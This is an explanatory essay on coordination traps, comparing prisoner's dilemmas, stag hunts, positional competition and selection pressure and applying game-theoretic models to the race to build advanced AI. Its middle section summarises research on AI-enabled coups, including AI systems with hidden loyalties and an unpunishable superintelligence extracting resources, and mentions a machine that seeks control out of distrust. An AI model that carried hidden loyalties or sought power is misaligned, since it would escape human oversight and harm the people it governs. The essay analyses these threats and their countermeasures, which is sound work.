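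The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's post *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, players compete for shares of a fixed total, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose a coalition with 90% of the players splits into nine blocs, each as large as the group of outsiders, and each bloc independently follows the outsiders' strategy. Because the rules are symmetric, all ten groups can expect equal shares, so the outsiders can expect only a tenth of the total.

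The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one bloc as large as the 40% outside it. The remaining 20% may win nothing, so the theorem guarantees the coalition only half. Taylor also points out that copying a strategy can be difficult because what works depends on location. For example, a landlocked country can't copy its neighbour's navy.

The resulting strategy is to grow as fast as rivals do and enjoy the results afterwards. People who write about space colonization give an extreme example, in which two civilizations send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. One civilization wants to fill the universe with happy people, and the other only wants to spread. The first can tell its probes to spread at full speed and start making happy people once there is nowhere new to go. These instructions take up little of a probe's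 memory. If they slowed it down by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years, and chance differences in the distance between stars would matter far more.

This works only if the race ends. It would end in space, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already too far away to reach, but it may never end on Earth. If the coalition reinvests everything for fifty years, it keeps its 90%, but the 111 years begin once it starts spending on what it values. Waiting helps only if the coalition can by then defend its holdings more easily, or if its rivals have changed.

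A power that defers what it wants must also still want it at the end. A program can keep an exact copy of its instructions for a billion years, but a country that gives up holidays for a century may promote the people who never missed them, and may end up with no leaders who want the holidays back.

An actor can't copy some strategies without giving up the values it wants them to serve. If the fastest way to grow is to work prisoners to death, a decent power can't do that and make up for it later. Other asymmetries are physical. People need clean air and food, while a rival made of machines could poison the air with little harm to itself. A rival might also threaten to destroy what both sides want. Taylor's theorem excludes this possibility by holding the total fixed.

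Rivals who value growth for its own sake are harder still to deal with. When two powers race for resources they want for some further purpose, both would prefer a slower race that wasted less, so they could agree to slow down and split the savings. A power that values expansion itself gains nothing from slowing down. It might burn a whole star system's fuel to reach the next one slightly sooner, which a power that wanted to live there would never do. Against such a rival, the others need strong defences, a penalty they can impose, or enough control to prevent it from arising.

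### The case against one power

That kind of control frightens many people who accept the rest of the argument. Alexander, who warns of the danger of a Stalin, calls the choice between central control and competition a hard trade-off. Carlsmith observes that by the end of 'Meditations on Moloch', Alexander has nevertheless sided with central control and is willing to accept a substantial part of that risk.

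Bostrom concedes that a singleton going bad is a serious risk, because the whole civilization would go bad with it. A badly run state, by contrast, falls behind other states. Its people can emigrate, adopt foreign inventions or take a freer country as a model for reform, and its neighbours may intervene. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, which might also last forever if surveillance and other technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

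*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) shows the value of being able to leave. It models a machine so powerful that nobody can punish it, but people can flee. The machine can take everything they have or skim off a part. Suppose skimming gets it 7 a year, while taking everything gets it 10 in the first year and 2 a year after that, because people leave. As in repeated dilemmas, the machine does better to skim if it gives next year at least 0.375 times the weight of this one. If people have nowhere to go, it can take 10 every year for as long as they produce anything, so skimming is never worthwhile, however patient the machine is.

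Rulers have also needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The head of a government or an AI company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for strategy, weapons and hacking to themselves. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules against misuse, several independent suppliers for critical government systems, and wider access to the most capable AI.

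Wider access also has dangers. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that as rival models catch up with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, it will take fewer people to cause serious political disruption. A group too small to overpower a government might still disable important systems at the right moment.

Even a single dominant actor with good intentions faces selection among its own factions. Ministries, companies and officials inside it still compete for budgets and promotions, and whoever controls those decides which traits are selected for. Muir could breed gentler hens because he had many cages to compare. In one enormous cage, the equivalent of a single dominant actor, the hens that pecked most would still have laid the most eggs, and he would have had no quieter cage to breed from.

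Something like this happened among people in Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics but was better than the geneticists at pleasing the party's leaders. In 1948, with Stalin's approval, he drove genetics out of Soviet universities and institutes. Geneticists abroad kept working, and their results helped his Soviet critics discredit him in the 1960s, but a world government that made the same mistake would have no foreign geneticists to learn from.

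Shared values don't remove the problem either. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, every AI system cares about people to some degree, but those that keep more of their resources grow faster. Care is a public good among them, so each does better if the others provide it. Bostrom expects a singleton to use taxes and bans to keep such pressures from overturning its constitution. He also suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies. That would bring back some differences between groups, but the singleton would still decide which groups counted as successful.

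### Why some people would take the risk

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, continuing the trend in which bands grew into chiefdoms, states and international organizations. If he is right, refusing to plan for one won't prevent it. Without an agreement in advance, the singleton may belong to whoever first gets a decisive technological lead, and he expects it would share its benefits less equally than one people had agreed on. An unplanned struggle might also end in a permanent alliance that protects some of the valued types, but only after a destructive and dangerous war.

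Eliezer Yudkowsky's reason is more urgent. He expects someone to build an AI that kills everybody unless somebody else uses AI to prevent it. His example of the power required is the ability to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do. He also points out that people fear similar reasoning in a power-hungry machine, which wants control because it doesn't trust anybody else's values.

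In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter suggests that leaders who believe such coups are a danger might put their own allies in charge of the AI companies or speed up the race with China. Another replies that fearing the other side will seize power can make you want more power yourself, although only one person or small group can win and it is very unlikely to be you.

Whether the coalition should hurry depends largely on the growth rates. When the outsiders hold 10%, a year's delay shrinks the coalition's share of the world's resources by about 0.2 percentage points if the outsiders gain 2% a year, and by about 1.8 points if they gain 20%. Suppose that forming a singleton now would secure the coalition's share but carry a 20% chance of permanent tyranny, that a tyranny is worth nothing, and that another year of work on the singleton's constitution would cut the chance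 to 19%. Waiting is then worthwhile in the slow case, but in the fast case the coalition loses more by waiting than it gains in safety. People who expect a sudden leap in AI abilities therefore have a reason to accept a riskier singleton than people who expect gradual change, even if both groups fear tyranny equally.

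## Whether one name for all of these misleads strategy

The argument for risking a singleton depends on selection pressure. If people put arms races, overfishing and long working hours under one name, they may apply that argument to problems in which selection plays little part. But there are also good reasons to use one name.

### The case for one name

In most of Alexander's examples, someone gives up something valuable to gain an advantage, and the others have to do the same or lose. People who have learned to see this pattern look for incentives before they look for someone to blame. If a factory owner would go bankrupt by raising wages, denouncing him achieves little, whichever mechanism is at work.

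The mathematics of these problems also overlaps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) points out that many standard games come from reordering the same four payoffs, T, R, P and S. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses these payoffs in a model where individuals choose rationally while evolution determines how much they care about each other's payoffs. With R=3, P=1 and S=0, the game is a stag hunt when T is below 3 and becomes a dilemma when T reaches 3, so a small change in one payoff can move a problem from one category to the other.

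Nearly every remedy also works by changing a payoff. A fine lowers T, a guarantee raises S, and a tax on a harmful type slows its growth. A promise is an exception, since it leaves the payoffs unchanged but changes what each actor expects to get. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how changing the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a game in which everyone's interests agree.

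The best practical argument for grouping these problems under one name is that people often can't tell which mechanism they are facing. A strong enough enforcer could fine defectors, reassure people who would cooperate if others did, cap contests and decide which types survive, so it would work even if nobody had identified the mechanism. Doctors sometimes prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic for the same reason. Whether such a broad remedy is sensible depends on its side effects, and those of a world authority could be terrible.

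### Five conditions for a tragedy

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) tries to formalize the resemblance among these problems as a theorem. He defines a structural tragedy by five conditions: (1) several actors decide independently; (2) each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking it harms the others; (3) each does better by seeking it, whatever the others do; (4) all would prefer that everyone held back rather than that everyone sought an advantage; and (5) something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of an authority or the difficulty of checking compliance. Together, these conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players and no enforcement. Dasdan finds all five in ten cases, including overgrazed pastures, bank runs, hockey helmets and climate change.

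Reformers can use the theorem to test remedies, because any remedy that leaves all five conditions in place will fail. But two of his own cases show that the shared label can hide large differences between problems.

Working hours are one example. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, but most people still work far longer than that. According to Dasdan, a firm that uses new technology to shorten hours loses customers to one that uses it to produce more. Suppose two equal firms share a market worth 100, each pays 20 for labour, and a new machine doubles what an hour of work produces. If both halve their hours, each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If both keep their hours and double their output, each earns 50 − 20 = 30. A firm that expands alone takes two thirds of the market and earns about 47, while the other earns about 23. The firms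 face a dilemma only because labour is cheap in this example. If each paid 40 for labour, halving hours would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Dasdan assumes that the gain in market share exceeds the extra labour cost, and cites the historical record of firms expanding.

His firms also compete for shares of a fixed total, so his main example is positional competition. He leaves consumers out of the calculation, but they benefit if extra output makes goods cheaper. As a remedy, an agreement to produce less might therefore help workers but harm consumers.

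The other case is bank runs, which Dasdan counts as tragedies because depositors gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw. But his third condition requires them to gain by withdrawing even if nobody else withdraws. Suppose a depositor gets 105 if everyone leaves their money in the bank and 100 if he alone takes his out. In a run, he gets 60 on average if he joins and 20 if he doesn't. This is a stag hunt, and by the confidence formula he has to be about 89% sure that the others will leave their money in before he does the same. If the government guarantees that he will get his 100 back whatever happens, that assurance removes his reason to run, and nobody has to be punished for withdrawing. Withdrawal was never dominant, although Dasdan credits deposit insurance with ending its dominance.

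He also scores how hard each problem is to solve by rating every condition from 10 to 10,000, multiplying the ratings together and taking the fifth root. Bank runs, climate change and nuclear rivalry all score 1,000. Yet deposit insurance has largely stopped runs by insured depositors, and nobody has found anything as simple for the other two.

### People who doubt that it is one problem

In "Slaying Alexander's Moloch", a post on his blog, Nintil, José Luis Ricón went through the examples in Alexander's essay and concluded that Alexander was mixing different problems. Nobody sacrifices another value in a prisoner's dilemma, he says, and cancer cells don't decide anything. Sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers. Business subsidies persist partly because the businesses want them, which makes them a conflict of interest rather than a trap that everybody hates. If he is right,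 some of the examples need remedies that have little to do with coordination. Ending subsidies, for instance, means defeating the companies that want them, because those companies wouldn't gain from any agreement that didn't compensate them.

Ricón also thinks Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change the outcome. We can check this roughly with the fish farms. A farmer who removes his filter gains $299 a month and costs the others $999 between them. If he values another farmer's dollar at 5 cents, he counts that harm as about $50 and removes the filter anyway. He would have to value it at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. At 5 cents, concern for others changes a decision only when the harm to them is more than 20 times the gain.

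He argues more convincingly that markets differ from evolution because people can plan ahead and learn from one another. A society that sees a problem coming can change its rules in time. But learning can also spread harmful practices. If hurrying customers is profitable, restaurants can copy the practice from each other much faster than it would spread through the closure of slower restaurants alone.

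In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for ideas about a possible research project on Moloch. One wasn't convinced that Moloch was a single concept, since the essay covers harms to third parties, hidden information and several other things. Another replied that the idea was clear enough, and defined it as competitors throwing away their own values for an advantage that doesn't last. That definition fits part of the essay well, but it leaves out the hidden pesticide on the Ethiopian coffee, where customers mainly need a laboratory test.

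Eliezer Yudkowsky later sorted the causes of institutional failure into three groups. In the first, the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well. In the second, they can't get information that others have. In the third, everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium although a better one exists, as when buyers and sellers stay on a poor website because everybody else is there. He admits that the grouping is somewhat arbitrary. It separates cases like the website from the prisoner's dilemma, in which the better outcome isn't an equilibrium, but it has no separate group for selection pressure.

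The LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* makes a bolder claim in its title. An example of a Schelling problem is a group of friends who want to drink together but prefer different pubs. The naval powers in Washington had a similar problem once they all wanted a treaty but disagreed about the ratio. More assurance doesn't settle such a dispute, because each side can be sure the other wants a deal and still hold out for better terms. One reader tested the post's claim on five supposed prisoner's dilemmas and thought it held for four. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people may use the term "prisoner's dilemma" too often.

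### Which remedy acts on which mechanism

The results of the previous sections fit into one table:

| Remedy | Dilemma | Stag hunt | Positional competition | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises** | Weak: breaking them still pays | Often enough: a believed promise makes cooperation the better choice | Weak: a rival who breaks one gains rank | Weak: those who keep them lose ground |
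| **Verification** | Helps only if someone acts on the findings | Strong: good news about the others is reason enough to join | Helps to police a cap, but saves nothing alone | Weak alone: a harmful type can spread in full view |
| **Penalties** | Strong if the expected fine exceeds the gain from defecting | Work, but assurance is usually cheaper | Strong if they enforce a limit that preserves rank | Strong if they cancel the growth advantage of every harmful competitor |
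| **Caps or taxes** | Strong if enforced: they remove the gain from defecting | Seldom needed: nobody wants to defect alone | Strong: they cut spending and can leave the odds unchanged | Taxes work if they outweigh the advantage; caps work if harmful types can't evade them |
| **Changed fitness criteria** | Slow, unless actors see the change and adjust | Slow: the same actors could cooperate at once | Partial: rivals may compete in a less harmful way, but rank stays scarce | Strong until somebody games the new criterion |
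| **Single dominant actor** | Works, but a local authority may be enough | Works, but an announcement may be enough | Can limit the contest, but can't put everyone first | Strong against outside rivals, but its own factions still compete |

Although penalties appear to work almost everywhere, which supports using one name, the same penalty can stop a dilemma and fail against selection. Suppose a city fines restaurant managers personally for hurrying customers. Most managers stop, but a few don't mind the fine. Their restaurants still serve more people and cover the rent more easily, so they spread. To stop them, the city has to take the money from the restaurants instead of the managers, or close the restaurants.

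### Two expensive mistakes

One mistake is to demand a world authority when assurance that others will cooperate would be enough. Ricón suggests on Nintil that the system in the country of electric shocks could begin to collapse when somebody tells his family over dinner that the rules are absurd. They agree and don't report him, and each of them then talks to friends. This is optimistic about families, since one informer could get the speaker killed. But it doesn't require a world authority, and people who think only a world authority can help won't try it.

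Pessimism can also make cooperation harder in a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the stag hunt table, a hunter who thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will cooperate expects 3 from hunting stag and 2.6 from hunting hare. If an essay about the inevitability of defection lowers his estimate to 40%, he expects 2 from stag and 2.4 from hare. If both hunters read the essay, they both hunt hare, get 2 each instead of 5, and conclude that the essay was right.

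The opposite mistake is to rely on pledges when those who keep them are being replaced. Dasdan reports that Petri Böckerman and Mika Maliranta found something like this in Finland. Exposure to international trade tended to close plants that paid a large share of their income to workers, and production moved to more competitive plants. Workers' share of income could therefore fall even if no surviving plant treated its workers worse.

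Auditors who check only compliance can easily miss a decline in how much of an industry a pledge covers. Suppose firms with 90% of an industry's output sign a pledge and all keep it, but the output of the other firms grows 10% a year faster. The pledge covers 78% of output after 10 years, half after 23 years and 17% after 40. Auditors could truthfully report perfect compliance every year. To detect the decline, they would also have to measure the share of output the pledge covers.

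Nobody seems to have measured whether people who talk about Moloch choose worse remedies than people who don't. Using the name doesn't commit anyone to demanding a world authority, since Alexander himself prescribes only a government for the fish farmers, but it may make that mistake easier.

### Questions to ask before choosing a remedy

Ricón's objections suggest first checking whether everyone involved dislikes the result. If some people like it, the problem is at least partly a conflict, and better coordination among the winners could make the problem worse. If everyone dislikes it, three questions help identify the mechanism.

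**Would each actor comply if sure that all the others would?** The answer separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that people defect out of fear in a stag hunt, but out of both fear and greed in a dilemma, and assurance removes only the fear. *Words are not Wind* (2023) illustrates the difference with two hunters. If one hunter has no food at home, his partner's promise to hunt is reason enough to join in, but if he has some stashed there, he can take the same promise as a chance to stay behind and eat everything himself. The question should be about what people would do if nobody could find out, because someone who complies only for fear of being caught is in a dilemma that somebody is already policing.

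A gain for everyone solves some of these problems but not others. If every fish farm's income doubled, every farmer would be better off. But if families are bidding for a fixed number of houses near good schools, doubling all their incomes would raise prices, and the same families would probably get the houses. When competition uses up most of a general gain in this way, growth won't solve the problem, but a cap, a tax or a smaller prize might.

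**If well-meaning people replaced all the actors, would the improvement last?** Well-meaning here means willing to accept a loss to keep an agreement. A thousand such farmers would leave their filters on, and if they all had savings, the lake might stay clean for decades. But if a poor season closes farms, the least scrupulous farmers gradually take over. The next step is then to find out what determines who stays in business and how large their advantage is.

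All of these questions can reveal a problem in the same case, because one actor may be afraid, greedy, concerned with rank and close to bankruptcy. The answers can also change over time.

### A fishing village

In a hypothetical village with 100 boats, each skipper can hold back or fish hard. If everyone holds back, each boat earns 3 a season. If everyone fishes hard, the stock shrinks and each earns 1. A villager who fishes hard while the rest hold back earns only 2, because the extra fish sell for little locally and his neighbours stop helping with repairs. A boat owned by an outside company would earn 4 doing the same, because the company doesn't depend on the neighbours and sells frozen fish abroad.

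| Share of the other boats holding back | Any boat that holds back | Village boat fishing hard | Company boat fishing hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At first, villagers own all the boats and are in a stag hunt. Each does better by holding back if more than half of the others do. One year a rumour spreads that most skippers will fish hard. Sixty do, while forty hold back on principle and earn about 1.2 each. A boat needs 1.3 to make its loan payments, so the forty lose their boats, and rival companies buy them.

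The sixty remaining villagers could still save themselves with a meeting. If they all trusted one another, about 60% of the other boats would be holding back, and each villager would earn 1.8 by joining them and 1.6 by fishing hard. But the company boats earn 2.8. Suppose their owners use the profits to buy two more village boats each year. After five years the companies own half of the fleet, and a villager now does slightly better by fishing hard even if he is certain that every other villager will hold back. Once the companies own all the boats, the stag hunt has become a dilemma. They earn 1 each, would earn 3 each if they all held back, and could each earn 4 by being the only one to fish hard. (If a single company had bought the whole fleet, it would have had every reason to spare the fish.)

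Selection removed the people who would have kept a promise and brought in owners who gain by breaking one, so this could happen without any skipper's character changing.

Remedies cost more the later they come. In the year of the rumour, lending 0.1 to each of the forty skippers would have cost 4 in total and kept them in business, though the village would still have needed a meeting to restore trust before the next season. By comparison, fishing hard eventually costs the fleet 200 every season. Another early remedy, restricting who may fish, would have kept the companies out. All of Ostrom's self-organised groups had such a restriction.

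By the end, only enforcement is likely to help. A company boat earns 1 more by fishing hard than by holding back, whatever the others do, so the expected fine has to be above 1. A fine taken from the boat's earnings deters skippers and also makes restrained boats more profitable than the others, so one rule deals with both the dilemma and the selection pressure. This works only if the rule covers every boat that can reach the fish. If boats from the next harbour escape the fine, they can keep fishing hard and use the profits to buy out the boats that obey.

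## Which mechanism drives the race to build advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public supports doing so. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote a typical reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which plans to spend over $53 billion working towards superintelligence, and warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

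This argument shows only that it is bad to pause while the other side builds. That is as true in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does not establish the usual conclusion that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in what a country would do if it were sure that the other side had paused.

### The switch from dilemma to stag hunt

In a simple model that appeared online in August 2026, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one side builds, it loses control of the machine with probability *p*, in which case both sides lose *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the other side loses *L*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first machine affects the payoffs.

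A side that is sure the other will pause can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* from building. That is better than 0 when

*p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Below this value the race is a dilemma, and above it the race is a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 90. The switch then comes at 10/100, or 10%. (All the figures in this example are arithmetic on the model. They aren't estimates of the real danger.)

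| Outcome for one side | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other pauses (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both build (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, the other builds (S) | −14 | −26 |

If the other side pauses, then at 5% a side gains 5 by building, but at 20% it would lose 10, so it would rather pause too. But if it expects the other side to build, it still does better at 20% by building (−18) than by pausing (−26).

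How sure each side has to be that the other will pause follows from the confidence formula for stag hunts:

| Probability of catastrophe | Losing costs 10 | Losing costs 30 | Losing costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dilemma | Dilemma | Dilemma |
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

Just above the switch, a government has to be almost certain that its rival will pause before it should pause too. At 12%, a government that is 75% sure its rival will pause should still build, even though both would be content to pause if they trusted each other. At 50%, even slight trust is enough to justify pausing.

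Fear of losing makes pausing harder but doesn't change the point at which the switch happens. A side that is certain nobody else will build can't lose the race, so *L* has no effect on what it does. *L* matters only when a side has some doubt about whether the other will build, and then it can matter a lot.

The switch depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. It comes at a 1% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at a 50% risk if the two are equal. A company head who hopes that superintelligence will save him from dying of old age may be much closer to the 50% case than his government is.

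### When a pause only slows the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar switch. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or speeds up, which makes development less safe. The first to finish gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival speeds up finishes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

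A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is worth more than *c*, the race is a dilemma. If it is worth less, the race is what RAND calls a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Speeding up alone then gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16. If doing so also brings a loss of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 20, they are in a stag hunt, where each needs to be 80% sure that the other will hold back before it is willing to do the same.

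In RAND's model, fear of losing does affect how high the cost must be to turn the race into a stag hunt. If the runner-up got 0 instead of 20, speeding up alone would be worth 20, and a cost of 18 would no longer be enough. The two models differ because in RAND's somebody builds AGI even if both countries are careful, so a country can still lose the race. An agreement to stop altogether therefore removes the fear of losing if both sides believe in it, while an agreement to slow down does not.

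### Whether more danger means less racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a race would also raise the risk of losing control of the superintelligence, of undermining liberal democracy, and of war between great powers, since a rival about to lose everything might well attack first. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

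In the simple model, this means that *p* rises with *W*, but so does the switching point. Doubling the value of winning from 10 to 20 moves the switching point from 10% to about 18%, so their conclusion holds only if a bigger prize increases the danger of the race faster than it increases the appeal of winning. That seems plausible for a weapon that could disarm everybody else, but less so for a technology that mostly makes its owner rich.

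*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also ends with a stag hunt. It reaches this result by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would reduce the risks. The change is reasonable, but the numbers are judgments, and a reader who thinks cooperation would achieve less could return the value to 3.

Another question is whether two builders are more dangerous than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares the possibilities for AI that improves itself. In a simple version of this game, each side gains 1 by going ahead and imposes a risk worth *r* on both. If the risks add up and *r* is 3/4, the two sides face a dilemma, because a side that goes ahead alone gets 1/4, but if both go ahead, each gets 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. If *r* rises to 3/2, each side does better by holding back whatever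 the other does, so they don't need a treaty.

If the risks aren't additive, because one catastrophe is as bad as two, the game at 3/2 is a stag hunt instead. A side that goes ahead gets −1/2 whatever the other does, and a side that holds back gets −3/2 if the other goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. According to the paper, the truth probably lies between these extremes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model. If the second mover faces the same probability of total loss whether it races or waits, waiting does not protect it, so it might as well race for a small chance of controlling the outcome. Greater danger then does not deter the race, and even widens the range of conditions in which rational actors go ahead at an expected loss.

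This largely agrees with the simple model, despite appearing to contradict it. In the simple model, too, a side that expects its rival to build will build at any danger short of certain catastrophe. Greater danger creates a good equilibrium in which both sides pause, but doesn't remove the bad one in which both build. The pessimistic conclusion assumes that each side already takes the other's racing for granted and that one side's restraint doesn't make the other more careful.

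### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state can have a lead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses to make its AI safe can still win, though its chances fall if the other state races. They find four cases: both states race, both pause, they face a stag hunt, or the leading state pauses while the other races.

Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the leader pauses while the other races, its chance of winning falls to 62%. With the low technological uncertainty that the paper uses in its first example, the formulas give these payoffs:

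| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because racing would risk a prize it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because careful work would leave it with almost no chance of winning.

More trust won't help here, because the leader will pause without reassurance and the laggard already knows this. But the leader gains 0.37 if the laggard pauses too, while the laggard loses only 0.09, so the leader could offer the laggard a share of the benefits. This would work only if the laggard believed that the leader would keep its promise after winning.

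Evenly matched states are less inclined to show restraint. Under the same assumptions about risk and uncertainty, they race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that both pause.

### A race that lasts for years

RAND also models a race with many rounds, in which two countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives and ends the game. If either breaks an agreement to keep to the baseline pace, the other speeds up for good. Suppose each country earns 3 a round from ordinary AI if both keep to the baseline and 1 if both speed up, while a country that speeds up alone earns 5. With the earlier payoffs and a cost of 10, the single-round race is a dilemma, but over many rounds the threat of retaliation keeps both countries at the baseline as long as the chance of AGI in any round is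 below about 60%. If the winner's prize is 200 instead of 100, the limit falls to about 32%.

In a repeated game, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and respond. Two countries that think AGI is decades away expect many rounds, so they can keep an agreement that would break down if they expected AGI next year.

Slow detection also helps the side that cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expresses this as the chance that the first side to break an agreement goes on to win. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth nothing. Suppose also that a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side notices the cheating at once, the cheat wins half of the races that avoid catastrophe. Its expected value is 0.8, which is less than it gets by keeping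 the agreement, so the race is a stag hunt. If slow detection gives the cheat time to build a lead, and it wins 90% of those races instead, its expected value rises to 1.44 and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no danger while the leading company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies race if this danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

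The boundaries of the middle range depend on profits. Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. The middle range, measured as a rate of disaster per unit of time, then runs from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, that is 0.5 to 1. In an example at 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets 0.340 if it slows down for a while and 0.345 if it keeps racing, a difference large enough to keep the race going.

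Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. That can't happen in the simple model or in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. It can happen here because the most advanced machine creates the danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. Whether it is pointless for one side to slow down alone therefore depends partly on how far ahead it is.

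Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can secretly work at full speed for a year while its rival moves at half speed, it gains a lead worth half a year of full-speed work before the rival can react. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay before a rival can react is short enough.

An older model leads to the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. In this model, the risk also grows as the teams learn more about each other, because a team that discovers it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But these teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can. Knowing a rival's position is therefore helpful when it lets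 a company catch a breach in time, but dangerous when it only shows how much risk the company needs to take to win.

### Penalties that companies accept in advance

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues model a race among teams that copy whoever is doing best. Careful teams pay more and work more slowly. Reckless teams work *s* times as fast, but a reckless winner loses everything with probability *p*. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gives the range in which the teams would do better if all were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway:

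1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the range runs from 33% to 78%. Ignoring the small sums that teams earn along the way, the race between two teams is a dilemma up to 67% and a stag hunt above it. Between 67% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though a careful team would not want to cheat another careful team, because a team has to be more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful before it takes the risk of being careful itself. The same difficulty arises just above the point where the simple model switches from a dilemma to a stag hunt.

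These percentages are so high because, in this model, the only effect of a disaster is that the reckless team loses its winnings. A 30% risk may be acceptable if failure would ruin only the product's maker, but not if it might kill other people. The model therefore suits ordinary commercial AI much better than superintelligence.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that penalizing every reckless team can stifle fast work that would have been worth the risk. When they instead let teams choose whether to pledge to be careful, and penalized only those that broke a pledge, caution spread where it was needed and fast work continued where the danger was low.

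This works because teams that pledge are careful only with others that have also pledged. A team that refuses to pledge has no careful rival to exploit, and a team that pledges falsely is punished. If punishing harms the punisher as much as the offender, some false pledging persists. A bigger problem arises when a disaster would harm everyone, because a careful team that responds to a refusal by becoming reckless adds to the danger it was trying to avoid.

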